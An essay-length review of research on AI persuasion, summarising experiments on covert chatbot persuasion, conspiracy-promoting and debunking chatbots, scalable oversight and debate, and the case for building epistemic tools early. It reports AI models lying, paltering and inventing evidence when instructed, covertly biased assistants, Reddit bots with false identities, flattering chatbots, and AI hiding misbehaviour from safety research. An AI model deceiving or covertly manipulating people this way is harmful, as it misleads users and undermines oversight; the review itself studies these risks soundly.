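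The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 study bonus participants donated to Save the Children. The researchers recruited canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked with AI gave 21.3 pence more. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that people may treat pennies from a study bonus very differently from their own savings.

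Most of the effect wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the fourteen-minute conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Volunteers in these experiments agreed to a conversation whose whole purpose was to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too,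 but then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), while the open conversation moved it by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were of similar size, each had about a thousand members, and chance alone could easily produce a difference as small as the covert argument's effect.

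This is compatible with AI's victory over the debaters, because the two studies measure different things. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two standard steps, in which people receive a message and then accept it. The contest with the debaters took the first step for granted, but in the eight-week study the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise. If it arose for one user in ten, and the chatbot was half as convincing with that user as in an open conversation, the average effect would be about 1 point, even though the technology was the same.

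Two other differences would have made the covert chatbot less persuasive. Someone who asks for help with a budget will notice 300 words on tax policy in the reply, so a covert chatbot can't use the large number of facts that AI's advantage depends on. And any opinion the covert chatbot shifted in the second week had six weeks to shift back, whereas the open conversation came at the end.

The contest with the debaters is evidence that AI can already beat the most skilled humans at written argument. But it won by about 3 to 5 points and without any irresistible technique, which is some way short of the super-persuasion that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. The eight-week study is evidence against a more insidious danger, in which a company biases its assistant slightly and millions of users change their minds without noticing. The paper concludes that survey experiments probably overstate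 the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an open argument. However, the study tested one policy for two months, and a biased assistant could push on many issues for years.

### Why sceptics expect small effects outside experiments

Several researchers had made a similar argument before the eight-week study appeared. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

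An AI conversation costs almost nothing, but campaigns still have to pay to get people's attention. Including that cost, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by ordinary methods. Campaigns would welcome that saving, but it is far smaller than the several-hundredfold reduction that the cost of the conversation alone might suggest, and it would probably not change politics much.

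Prior belief is the other obstacle. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has long argued that people are much less gullible than commonly supposed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) likewise acknowledge that people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, which may partly explain why mass persuasion is so hard. Their chatbots could nonetheless raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Prior belief may also explain why Americans changed their views much less than Canadians or Poles in the election experiments.

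Outside a study, people can also resist persuasion because they object to the persuader's motives. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most experiments compel participants to listen and do not account for whether they consider AI campaigning legitimate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less effective on all 60 British policy issues tested, while a simpler label had only a small effect. However, voters in the election experiments were still persuaded even though they knew that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

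### Elections and influence campaigns

The sceptics' expectations have held up fairly well in elections. Before the many national votes of 2024, commentators predicted that AI would flood them with effective falsehoods. There were alarming incidents. In New Hampshire, for example, as many as 20,000 voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. But Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results. Simon and Altay concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that traditional sources of influence had mattered far more. Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* against mistaking that outcome for stability.

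Persuasive chatbots had improved a lot by the American midterm elections of November 2026, and some campaigns used them to text with voters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign's report that only 1.7 per cent of the people it contacted replied. Of those who replied, 10 to 20 per cent kept the conversation going for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get about 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of that length. Even if the chatbot moved the people in those long conversations by the full 21 points found for open conversation in the eight-week study, it would win over roughly 35 to 70 of them.

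Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of it, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. However, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and because advertisements are one-way messages, we can infer little from them about the effect of a long conversation with an AI.

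Foreign influence campaigns have also had little detectable effect. In its first report on the subject, in 2024, OpenAI described five operations that had used its models and rated none above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had resorted to replying to their own posts with ChatGPT. The report is now two and a half years old, and the most effective operations may have gone undetected.

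AI's clearest success in the field came from a University of Zurich experiment, made public in 2025, in which researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a section of Reddit where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Linch reports that the accounts outperformed 98 per cent of ordinary users. The accounts also took on false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a public outcry, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later examined the accounts' tactics. Linch thinks the lying makes this a better guide to real abuse than most experiments, because real manipulators will lie too. But the users had come to the forum to have their views challenged, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

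Linch judges from this evidence that AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and attracting attention. This is a notable concession because Forethought has done much to publicise the danger of persuasive AI.

### Advisers that people consult every day

Campaign messages and fake accounts have to compete for people's attention, while people who consult an AI assistant are already paying attention to it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If a billion people consulted an AI adviser every day, we could infer little about its influence from the failure of campaign texts.

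People may be less guarded with an AI than with a person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which an AI argued with participants about trivial questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. People might defend their political views harder.

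The eight-week study is the most direct test of this channel so far, and it suggests that casual remarks from an assistant have little effect. It doesn't show what happens when users ask the assistant for its view. Someone who asks which party has the better plan for hospitals has started the kind of open conversation that moved people by 21 points. Millions of Americans already use chatbots to find information about elections, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

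Regular use could also renew an effect before it faded. Suppose one conversation a month moves someone by 10 points and 40 per cent of any shift survives until the next, which is close to what Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found for GPT-4o. The total shift would then level off at just under 17 points, and most of it would fade within months if the conversations stopped. This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which seems to overstate the AI's effect. But people may trust an AI adviser they have used for years more than an unfamiliar one in an experiment, and no one has yet measured how much difference that makes.

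## Whether AI persuasion favours truth over falsehood

A chatbot that can change people's minds is dangerous if it can persuade them equally well of any claim, but useful if it persuades them mainly of true ones. In an August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden measures asymmetric persuasion by comparing how good AI is at persuading people of true things with how good it is at persuading them of anything.

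The agenda depends more on whether AI persuasion favours truth than on how strong it is. If AI argues better for truth than for falsehood, stronger persuasion should on balance make people's beliefs more accurate. If it argues equally well for anything, beliefs could depend less on the facts and more on the wishes of whoever controls the AI. Finnveden had warned of this in a list of project ideas for Forethought that January.

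### A worked example

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. She knows that AI can make a convincing case for 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Of 100 such claims, 50 are true, and AI can argue convincingly for 45 of those and for 15 of the false ones. Three quarters of the convincing cases are therefore for true claims, so hearing one should raise her belief from 50 to 75 per cent. AI fails on the other 5 true claims and 35 false ones, so a failed attempt should lower her belief from 50 to 12.5 per cent.

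If AI improves at arguing for falsehoods until it can make a convincing case for 90 per cent of false claims as well as true ones, she would hear convincing cases for 45 true claims and 45 false ones. Hearing a convincing case should then leave her belief in a claim at 50 per cent. This is the undercutting defeater described earlier, and it means that even arguments for true claims should no longer persuade her.

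A more persuasive AI would not give a listener better reason to believe what it convinced her of unless the ratio of its success rates for true and false claims also improved. Suppose an AI convinced her of only 30 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones. It would usually fail to persuade her, but if true and false claims were equally common, she could be 75 per cent confident in any claim it did convince her of, because it would be three times as likely to convince her of a true claim as of a false one.

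The example assumes that the listener knows these rates. If she doesn't, she may still be 75 per cent confident in each claim she hears a convincing argument for, when only half of those claims are true. The example also assumes that true and false claims have equal numbers of advocates. If propagandists pushed ten false claims for every true one, fewer than a quarter of the convincing arguments she heard would be for true claims, even at the original three-to-one ratio.

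### How the hopeful view began

Much of the optimism about AI persuasion comes from an experiment on conspiracy theories. Psychologists had often argued that these beliefs meet needs, such as for certainty or control, which would make them hard to change with evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that the evidence had been too generic. Someone who believes in a plot behind the 11 September attacks may know dozens of supposed facts about melting steel, and a standard leaflet addresses few of them.

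Researchers asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why they accepted it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In the treatment group, the model then tried to refute each participant's evidence over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. The control group talked with it about an unrelated topic. The researchers told all participants they were talking to an AI.

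Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20 per cent. In the first of the two main experiments, the fall was 16.8 points larger than in the control group, and 27 per cent of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview. Belief that there was fraud in the 2020 presidential election also fell. The effect had not measurably faded when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months.

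These figures come from the paper's original version, which contained mistakes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science* in 2026, Phelan explained that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses. The fall in belief was still about 20 per cent and still lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

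The effect seems real, but the study could not show whether truth has an advantage, because the AI only argued against conspiracy theories. A model that was just as good at promoting them would have produced the same results. Finnveden did have some evidence of such an advantage in 2024, from a safety test called "web of lies", in which the models of the time seemed much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones.

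### When AI argues for the conspiracy

In 2026, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for it or against it. The researchers chose undecided people because committed believers and sceptics differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. Fact-checking software rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true.

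| Model and instructions | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to lie | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, free to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, instructed to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to lie | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, free to lie | +16.1 | −25.3 |
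| Grok 4, free to lie | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as persuasive arguing for a conspiracy theory as arguing against it. Its safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary version tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. The newer models changed people's beliefs more, with no consistent advantage for either side. On average, then, the results were close to the second case in the worked example, where an argument's being convincing is no evidence about whether its conclusion is true.

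In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it, a difference that the averages do not show. If AI argued for each side equally often, about 70 per cent of people whose views changed that much would have moved towards the truth. Part of the gap may be due to the scale, because participants started at 55 on average. A 40-point rise would take them almost to certainty, while a 40-point fall would leave them at 15.

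The instruction to be accurate changed the balance much more. It cut the AI's ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two thirds and barely affected its ability to debunk them. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it began setting out accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. When the AI did try to promote the theory, it had about 64 per cent of the effect it had without the instruction.

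Some effect remained because accurate statements can mislead. A chatbot can truthfully mention that the CIA once drugged people without their consent, and leave the listener to infer that the trails behind aeroplanes are chemicals sprayed on the public in secret. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering. When ordinary GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy and was free to lie, even the most accurate quarter of its conversations raised belief by 11.5 points. Checking each sentence for accuracy would therefore miss a good deal of deception.

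OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did not need the instruction. The researchers gave it permission to invent evidence, as they did the other newer models, but it tried to promote the conspiracy only 21 per cent of the time and usually argued against it. Belief in the conspiracy fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. This suggests that developers can build an advantage for truth into a model, but doing so does not stop a propagandist from using a different one.

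### Whether evidence is on the side of truth

The main reason to expect truth to have a natural advantage is that true claims have more and better evidence behind them. Evidence does seem to be what makes debunking work. *Just the facts* describes an experiment on 1,297 people in which debunking conversations remained effective under most of the eight variations tested. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, conclude from such experiments that relevant facts are the key ingredient.

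But listeners respond to claims that look factual, and an AI that is free to invent such claims can do so for either side. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the large British study and the election experiments described earlier, notes that false claims in both were as persuasive as true ones. The experiments therefore support only the narrower argument that true claims have an advantage when something forces the persuader to be accurate.

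The advantage may also be smaller for recent events. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested AI debunking a few days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The AI lowered belief in conspiracies about each event by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 points compared with reading a list of the known facts. Almost nothing was publicly known about the motives of the gunman who shot at Trump, and in those conversations the AI relied less on evidence than it had for older conspiracies. It more often stressed how little anyone knew or asked what would change the person's mind. The conversations may have made some people less suspicious of later events, but the follow-up results were mixed.

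Seven points is roughly half the effect on older theories, although different people took part. Many disputed claims in an intelligence explosion would be about new events or discoveries, so AI systems arguing for the truth would often have little established evidence to use. They might still help by encouraging people to think. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* found that a chatbot could weaken conspiracy beliefs by prompting people to reflect on their own uncertainties.

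The results give little support to the pessimists' opposite argument, that liars have an advantage because they can choose whatever claim would be most persuasive, while honest speakers have to work with the facts. If this freedom were a large advantage, the models should have been better at promoting conspiracies than at debunking them, and they were not. Models that lied more were not more persuasive either. When the models promoted conspiracies, 89 per cent of Gemini's checkable claims were false, compared with 41 per cent of Claude's, yet Claude raised belief more. Three models are too few to settle whether lying makes a persuader more effective.

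### Whether corrections can keep up

A lie should also be easier to expose when everyone has an AI that can check it. After each conversation promoting a conspiracy, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the participant that the model had misled them, then used another copy of the model to rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, leaving people less convinced than they were at the start. One participant initially thought it 49 per cent likely that the government was using aircraft trails to control behaviour. That estimate rose to 99 per cent after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence and fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

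This is good evidence that false beliefs created by AI are not especially hard to correct. But the correction came immediately, and every participant received it. Outside an experiment, someone who has just heard a satisfying explanation has little reason to look for a rebuttal. If a false argument raises belief by 13.6 points and a correction lowers it by 19.2, the correction has to reach about 71 per cent of the audience to return average belief to its starting level.

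Checking an AI's claims without help takes too long. Each conversation contained about 13 checkable claims, so a careful listener who spent five minutes on each would need more than an hour. A rival AI could check them in seconds, but that would help only if the listener asked it to and had some reason to trust it over the first.

What people share may matter as much as what they believe. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share them. When the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for a theory, that proportion rose by no more than 9 points with any model, which could be due to chance. The difference appeared even among people whose private beliefs had not moved in the AI's direction.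 The researchers suggest that people are more cautious about posting something that might turn out to be false because doing so could damage their reputation.

If people behave this way on real social networks, true claims could spread further than false ones, even though AI persuades individuals of both equally well. However, the participants began undecided, and a committed believer who posts to other believers has less reputation to lose.

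### Whether the market selects honest models

MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that competition will favour honest AI, but this requires users to recognise honesty, and the evidence that they can is weak. In the first two conspiracy experiments, participants thought the AI that promoted the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information than the one that debunked it. They also found it less adversarial and about equally unbiased. In the first experiment, their trust in AI in general rose more after the AI had misled them. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions, the debunking AI received slightly higher ratings overall.

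A model therefore doesn't seem to lose much goodwill by being honest, but users don't reliably penalise dishonesty either. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was badly wrong.

The market argument is strongest where customers eventually learn the truth. A programmer soon notices that a model's code doesn't run, and may switch to a competitor. Someone who asks whether a foreign government staged an attack may never find out, so the company loses no business by answering inaccurately. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, three of the four leading models promoted falsehoods when instructed to. This means that people who want to deceive others can use a commercially successful model to do so. It doesn't prove that competition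 had failed, because ordinary users seldom see such instructions and may well have received accurate answers from the same models.

Training adds to the problem because developers can measure approval more easily than truth. Finnveden observes that it is easier to tell whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. A company can ask a million users whether they liked an answer about tax policy, but economists might need years to establish whether it was right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did not test this argument directly, but chatbots' tendency to flatter users suggests that it has some force.

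### Checking arguments one step at a time

Since truth has no reliable natural advantage, the agenda includes looking for ways to create one. One approach is scalable oversight, a set of methods that let people check work they could not have produced themselves, usually with help from AI. Researchers developed these methods mainly to supervise AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Finnveden thinks they would also give truth more of an advantage in persuasion, because people could become more sceptical of unsupported claims from AI while still accepting conclusions whose reasoning they could check.

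Suppose an AI adviser produces an argument that inspectors could not enforce a proposed treaty, in 50 short steps with a source for each. An official has time to check only ten steps, which she picks at random. If five of the 50 are false, she has about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, her chance of finding it is 20 per cent, even though the whole conclusion may depend on that step. Random checking works best when an adviser makes many false claims, and the official would need AI help to find the steps most worth checking.

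Paltering is a harder problem because every statement may be true. To prevent it, an argument would have to spell out its inferences as well as its facts, so that anyone who accepted each step would have to accept the conclusion. Finnveden calls this ideal but perhaps infeasible. Such an argument is easier to imagine for a proof or a budget than for a judgement about a rival government's intentions, which depends on many weak clues and on what the adviser has left out.

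In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's omissions and weakest claim, so the judge can concentrate on a few disputed points. If one AI cites the CIA's drug experiments as evidence about aircraft trails, the other can explain why they are irrelevant. The method relies on it being harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

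The corrections in the conspiracy experiments resemble half of such a debate, and they worked well. But the AI that had promoted the conspiracy had no chance to reply, and the researchers had already told participants that it had misled them. A judge in a real debate would have to work out which side was misleading her. Finnveden also cautions that a method that works on technical questions may not work on controversial ones, and recommends testing it on controversial questions. A judge who already favours one party may simply declare its advocate the winner.

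### Rules against contradiction

Finnveden also proposes rules for the companies and campaigns behind the AI. One would forbid an AI from systematically making contradictory statements to different audiences. For example, a campaign's chatbot could not tell farmers that its candidate would keep a fuel subsidy while telling environmentalists that she would abolish it. Independent evaluators could check for violations by posing as many different voters and comparing the answers.

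This rule is attractive because evaluators can spot a contradiction without deciding which statement is true. Finnveden is wary of laws against false statements as such, because a government could use them to enforce its own politics. A consistency rule is harder to abuse in this way, although evaluators would still have to judge whether two differently worded answers conflict.

However, the rule would probably do little to weaken persuasion. A chatbot could comply while telling everyone the same lie, or while telling farmers only about the subsidy and environmentalists only about a new national park. Personalisation added less than half a point to persuasion in the largest British study, so a propagandist who had to give everyone the same message would lose very little. The rule would mainly help critics, who could answer a single public position more easily than thousands of private ones.

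Evaluators could also look for subtler bias. Finnveden suggests giving an AI pairs of questions that differ only in whether they touch on its developer's commercial interests, and checking whether its answers become more evasive or rely on different sources. In another test, people would answer factual questions after discussing related topics with the AI. If they did worse than people who had not used it, the AI might be misleading them even if no single statement was false.

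Finnveden also suggests, following Tom Davidson, measuring asymmetric persuasion for each kind of argument. Researchers would train AI systems to persuade people of both true and false answers to questions with known answers, and record which techniques worked for both. Suppose appeals to a suspicious coincidence convinced people of 60 per cent of true answers and the same share of false ones, while predictions the listener could check convinced them of 60 per cent of true answers and 20 per cent of false ones. People could then learn to ignore appeals to coincidence and give weight to checkable predictions, and an AI assistant could point out when an argument used either technique. Finnveden hopes the lessons would carry over to questions without known answers, such as ethical ones, but the experiments could not confirm that.

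## The argument for building tools early

AI can already out-argue skilled people in writing, and truth gains little from this unless developers or regulators give it an advantage. Forethought's researchers think people should therefore start building protective tools now. Their reasons come from three works: MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper on the intelligence explosion, Finnveden's 2024 essay, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's paper on AI tools. Together these make an argument with six premises:

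1. Better collective reasoning would help with most of the other challenges of an intelligence explosion, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue.
2. They also think that AI that disrupts collective reasoning may arrive before AI that can manage the disruption.
3. Finnveden adds that early conditions tend to persist, so a bad start would be hard to correct.
4. The market will supply too few of these tools, or supply them too late, according to Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt.
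5. They believe a modest effort could bring the tools forward by enough to matter.
6. They also point out that people can make this effort without anyone else's consent.

### Better reasoning helps with most other challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse favour improving decision-making in general, because officials who weigh evidence well will handle subjects as different as asteroid mining and biological attacks better. A treaty on asteroid mining does nothing to prevent a biological attack. Better decision-making should also help with problems nobody has thought of yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even a diligent forecaster in 1925 could have foreseen many of the century's main challenges.

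Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt break the response to any danger into three steps. People have to identify the danger and what might work against it, agree on a plan, and carry it out. AI for epistemics helps with the first step and coordination tools with the second.

The argument assumes that bad outcomes result largely from mistakes. Finnveden makes this claim about AI takeover and thinks it is also true of human extinction, because powerful people could probably stop the few who want extinction. 80,000 Hours cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war because they cannot share information or make reliable promises, even when a settlement would be better for everyone. 80,000 Hours also gives the example of institutions ignoring climate scientists for decades. This example fits less well, because the scientists had already made their forecasts, so a better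 forecasting tool might not have changed much.

The main objection is that the tools would also help bad actors. A dictator with accurate forecasts of protests could arrest the organisers in advance, and a small group with good negotiation software could settle the terms of a coup more easily. 80,000 Hours accepts this but guesses that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation. It also suggests that people who expect AI to make everyone much richer will have more reason to cooperate. It recommends giving many people and institutions access to the tools, so that no group gains a dangerous advantage.

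The first reply is weaker than it sounds because it relies on the number of well-meaning users rather than the amount of harm. Suppose 99 governments each use a tool to avert a disaster that would have killed 1,000 people, and one government uses it to win a war that kills 200,000. Although 99 per cent of the users meant well, the tool led to a net loss of about 100,000 lives. 80,000 Hours admits that its optimism won't hold for every tool and advises developers to judge the potential for misuse case by case. That advice is sound, but it means the premise supports only some tools.

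Wide access would make it harder for one group to dominate, but it would also equip every small group that wants to do harm. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on cybersecurity, explores the opposite policy of giving defenders better access to AI than attackers. It cautions that developers can't yet justify or calibrate different levels of access without much more detailed threat models. The policy would be even harder to apply to forecasting, because the same ministry might use a forecast to prevent a famine and to win an election unfairly.

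### Disruption may come before the means to manage it

Some people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, think the only preparation needed is for keeping it under control. They reason that other challenges won't matter if it escapes control, and that it can solve them if it does what people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today makes a difference only until AI can search faster.

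They reject it for problems that arrive early, which they think include epistemic disruption. AI might damage a society's reasoning well before anyone can use AI to govern the damage. They present this as a possibility and say little about why the damage would come first.

Finnveden supports this argument by comparing understanding the world with building new technology. Engineers usually get clearer feedback than strategists do, and can more easily build precise mathematical models and divide a problem among specialists. Someone who predicts the effects of a policy has to combine messy evidence from many fields and correct for political bias. All of these differences have exceptions. But if AI improves fastest where feedback is good, dangerous technology will tend to arrive before the understanding needed to govern it, and so will persuasive AI, as discussed earlier.

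*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from outside Forethought, treats the order as an open question. It considers what happens when AI speeds up AI research. AI forecasting could help authorities predict when and how someone might attack with biological or chemical weapons. If forecasting is easier to automate than the skills needed to make such weapons, faster AI research would leave defenders better prepared at every stage. But safety research might lag because its success is hard to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues also warn that institutions may not speed up as AI does, although rapid progress could frighten governments into reform. They want companies to track whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as other research, which would replace some of this speculation with data.

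Another objection is that later AI will build better tools than people can build today. 80,000 Hours replies that waiting could mean having no good tools until after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. By then it might be too late to avoid a catastrophe. This is a strong argument against simply waiting, but it does not establish that tools built today will still be useful when the danger comes.

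A better answer, from MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that some of the delay has nothing to do with AI. Officials need time to learn to use and trust an AI adviser, and government purchasing rules may keep it out of their offices. Some agreements are also possible only for a limited time. Two rival powers might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them. Once one of them has won the race to superintelligence, it has no reason to share, so even a brilliant AI negotiator would come too late to secure the deal.

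### Early conditions may persist

Finnveden calls the arguments for path dependence, including the feedback argument described earlier, less solid than those for the importance of epistemics.

Another reason to build tools early is that people may agree on a method more easily before they know what it will conclude. Suppose two parties disagree about whether a higher minimum wage would destroy jobs. Before an AI system has studied the question, both expect its findings to support them, so both might agree to fund the system and publish the results. Once the findings are known, the losing party has a reason to cut the funding. Finnveden calls the earlier situation a "veil of ignorance", a term from philosophy. The argument is persuasive, but it applies only to people confident enough to risk being wrong in public.

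Finnveden also points out that societies today reason worse than their evidence allows because political and selfish motives distort people's beliefs, and that better AI won't automatically remove those motives. This is good evidence that bad reasoning can last, but not that early choices caused it, as path dependence requires. Finnveden finds it equally easy to imagine leading AI companies working continuously on forecasting and strategic analysis and sharing the results, or using AI almost entirely for technical research, but concedes that this may reflect only ignorance about which future is coming.

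MacAskill and Moorhouse give a firmer example of persistence: the last major international agreement on outer space, which has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. But treaties last partly because many governments have to agree to change them, whereas someone who loses faith in a chatbot can quickly switch to another. Early decisions about laws and technical standards therefore seem more likely to last than early habits of trust.

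Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concede that it is hard to give any application a strong and lasting boost, because companies or newer technology will usually catch up, but argue that building early can still be worthwhile if the boost comes at a crucial time. For example, a tool that gives a government better forecasts for only six months is worth building if the government decides during those months whether to automate its army.

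### Why the market leaves gaps

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades, because companies will eventually build most things that customers want. But they say the market "has gaps, and needs time to work". Investors are putting money into AI because many good opportunities remain untaken, so almost any application could use more people and money. Extra effort might bring the most profitable or fashionable applications forward by only weeks or months, but it might bring less profitable or harder-to-imagine ones forward by many months or even years.

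The gaps in what the market provides are largest for tools that benefit people who don't pay for them. A hedge fund will buy accurate forecasts of the oil price and keep them secret. Nobody has the same incentive to pay for a forecast of whether an AI regulation will backfire, although millions of people might benefit from the forecast. Software that verifies arms treaties has a handful of possible customers, and most of the people it would protect are not customers.

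80,000 Hours accepts part of the objection that companies will build the tools anyway, agreeing that work on a commercially attractive product will usually make less difference. But it argues that people can choose products the market neglects, such as AI that helps with ethical questions, and can make other products arrive sooner. Even a project that a competitor overtakes might attract investment or provide lessons that speed up the next tool.

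As evidence of delay, it cites the mRNA technology behind the main COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers had shown by the mid-2000s that the technology worked, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. The example also supports the case against building tools early, because most of the delay came before anyone needed a COVID-19 vaccine, and once governments urgently wanted one, it took less than a year. An epistemic crisis might create equally urgent demand for fact-checking tools. A similar response time would be somewhat reassuring at today's pace of change, but much less so if change were ten times faster.

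The reply is strong for treaty verification and public-interest forecasting but weak for general research assistants and everyday fact-checking, which large AI companies already have reasons to improve. To the extent that competition favours honest models, as MacAskill and Moorhouse hope, the market will achieve some of the agenda's goals.

### How a small speed-up could change the order

Building these tools early is a form of differential technology development, which generally includes delaying dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. Forethought's appendices distinguish the narrower aim of speeding up useful applications of AI from attempts to make AI itself develop along safer lines, for example by favouring designs that are easier to inspect. They also relate this aim to "def/acc" (defensive acceleration), the broader idea of speeding up technologies that protect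 people.

Suppose software for faking official documents becomes good enough to fool banks and courts in month 12, and a tool that reliably detects the fakes arrives in month 14. If extra effort brings the detector forward by three months, it arrives in month 11, a month before the faking software is good enough. The following table adds two complications.

| Case | Harmful capability arrives | Protective tool in use | Result |
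|---|---|---|---|
| No special effort | Month 12 | Month 14 | Two months without protection |
| Three-month speed-up | Month 12 | Month 11 | Protection one month early |
| Same speed-up, but the work also brings the harm forward by two months | Month 10 | Month 11 | One month without protection |
| Same speed-up, but users take four months to adopt the tool | Month 12 | Month 15 | Three months without protection |

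If technology changed ten times faster than normal, the original two-month gap would contain 20 months' worth of ordinary change. Forgers would have all the new techniques and targets from that change before anyone could detect their work. This is why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think small differences in timing matter so much when AI is advancing rapidly.

If an intelligence explosion made progress ten times faster, releasing a tool three months sooner would be equivalent to 30 months of ordinary progress. No team could gain those three months just by working harder at the last moment. It would have to remove delays in advance. If the training data, the tests and the first customers are ready when a sufficiently capable model appears, the tool can follow almost at once.

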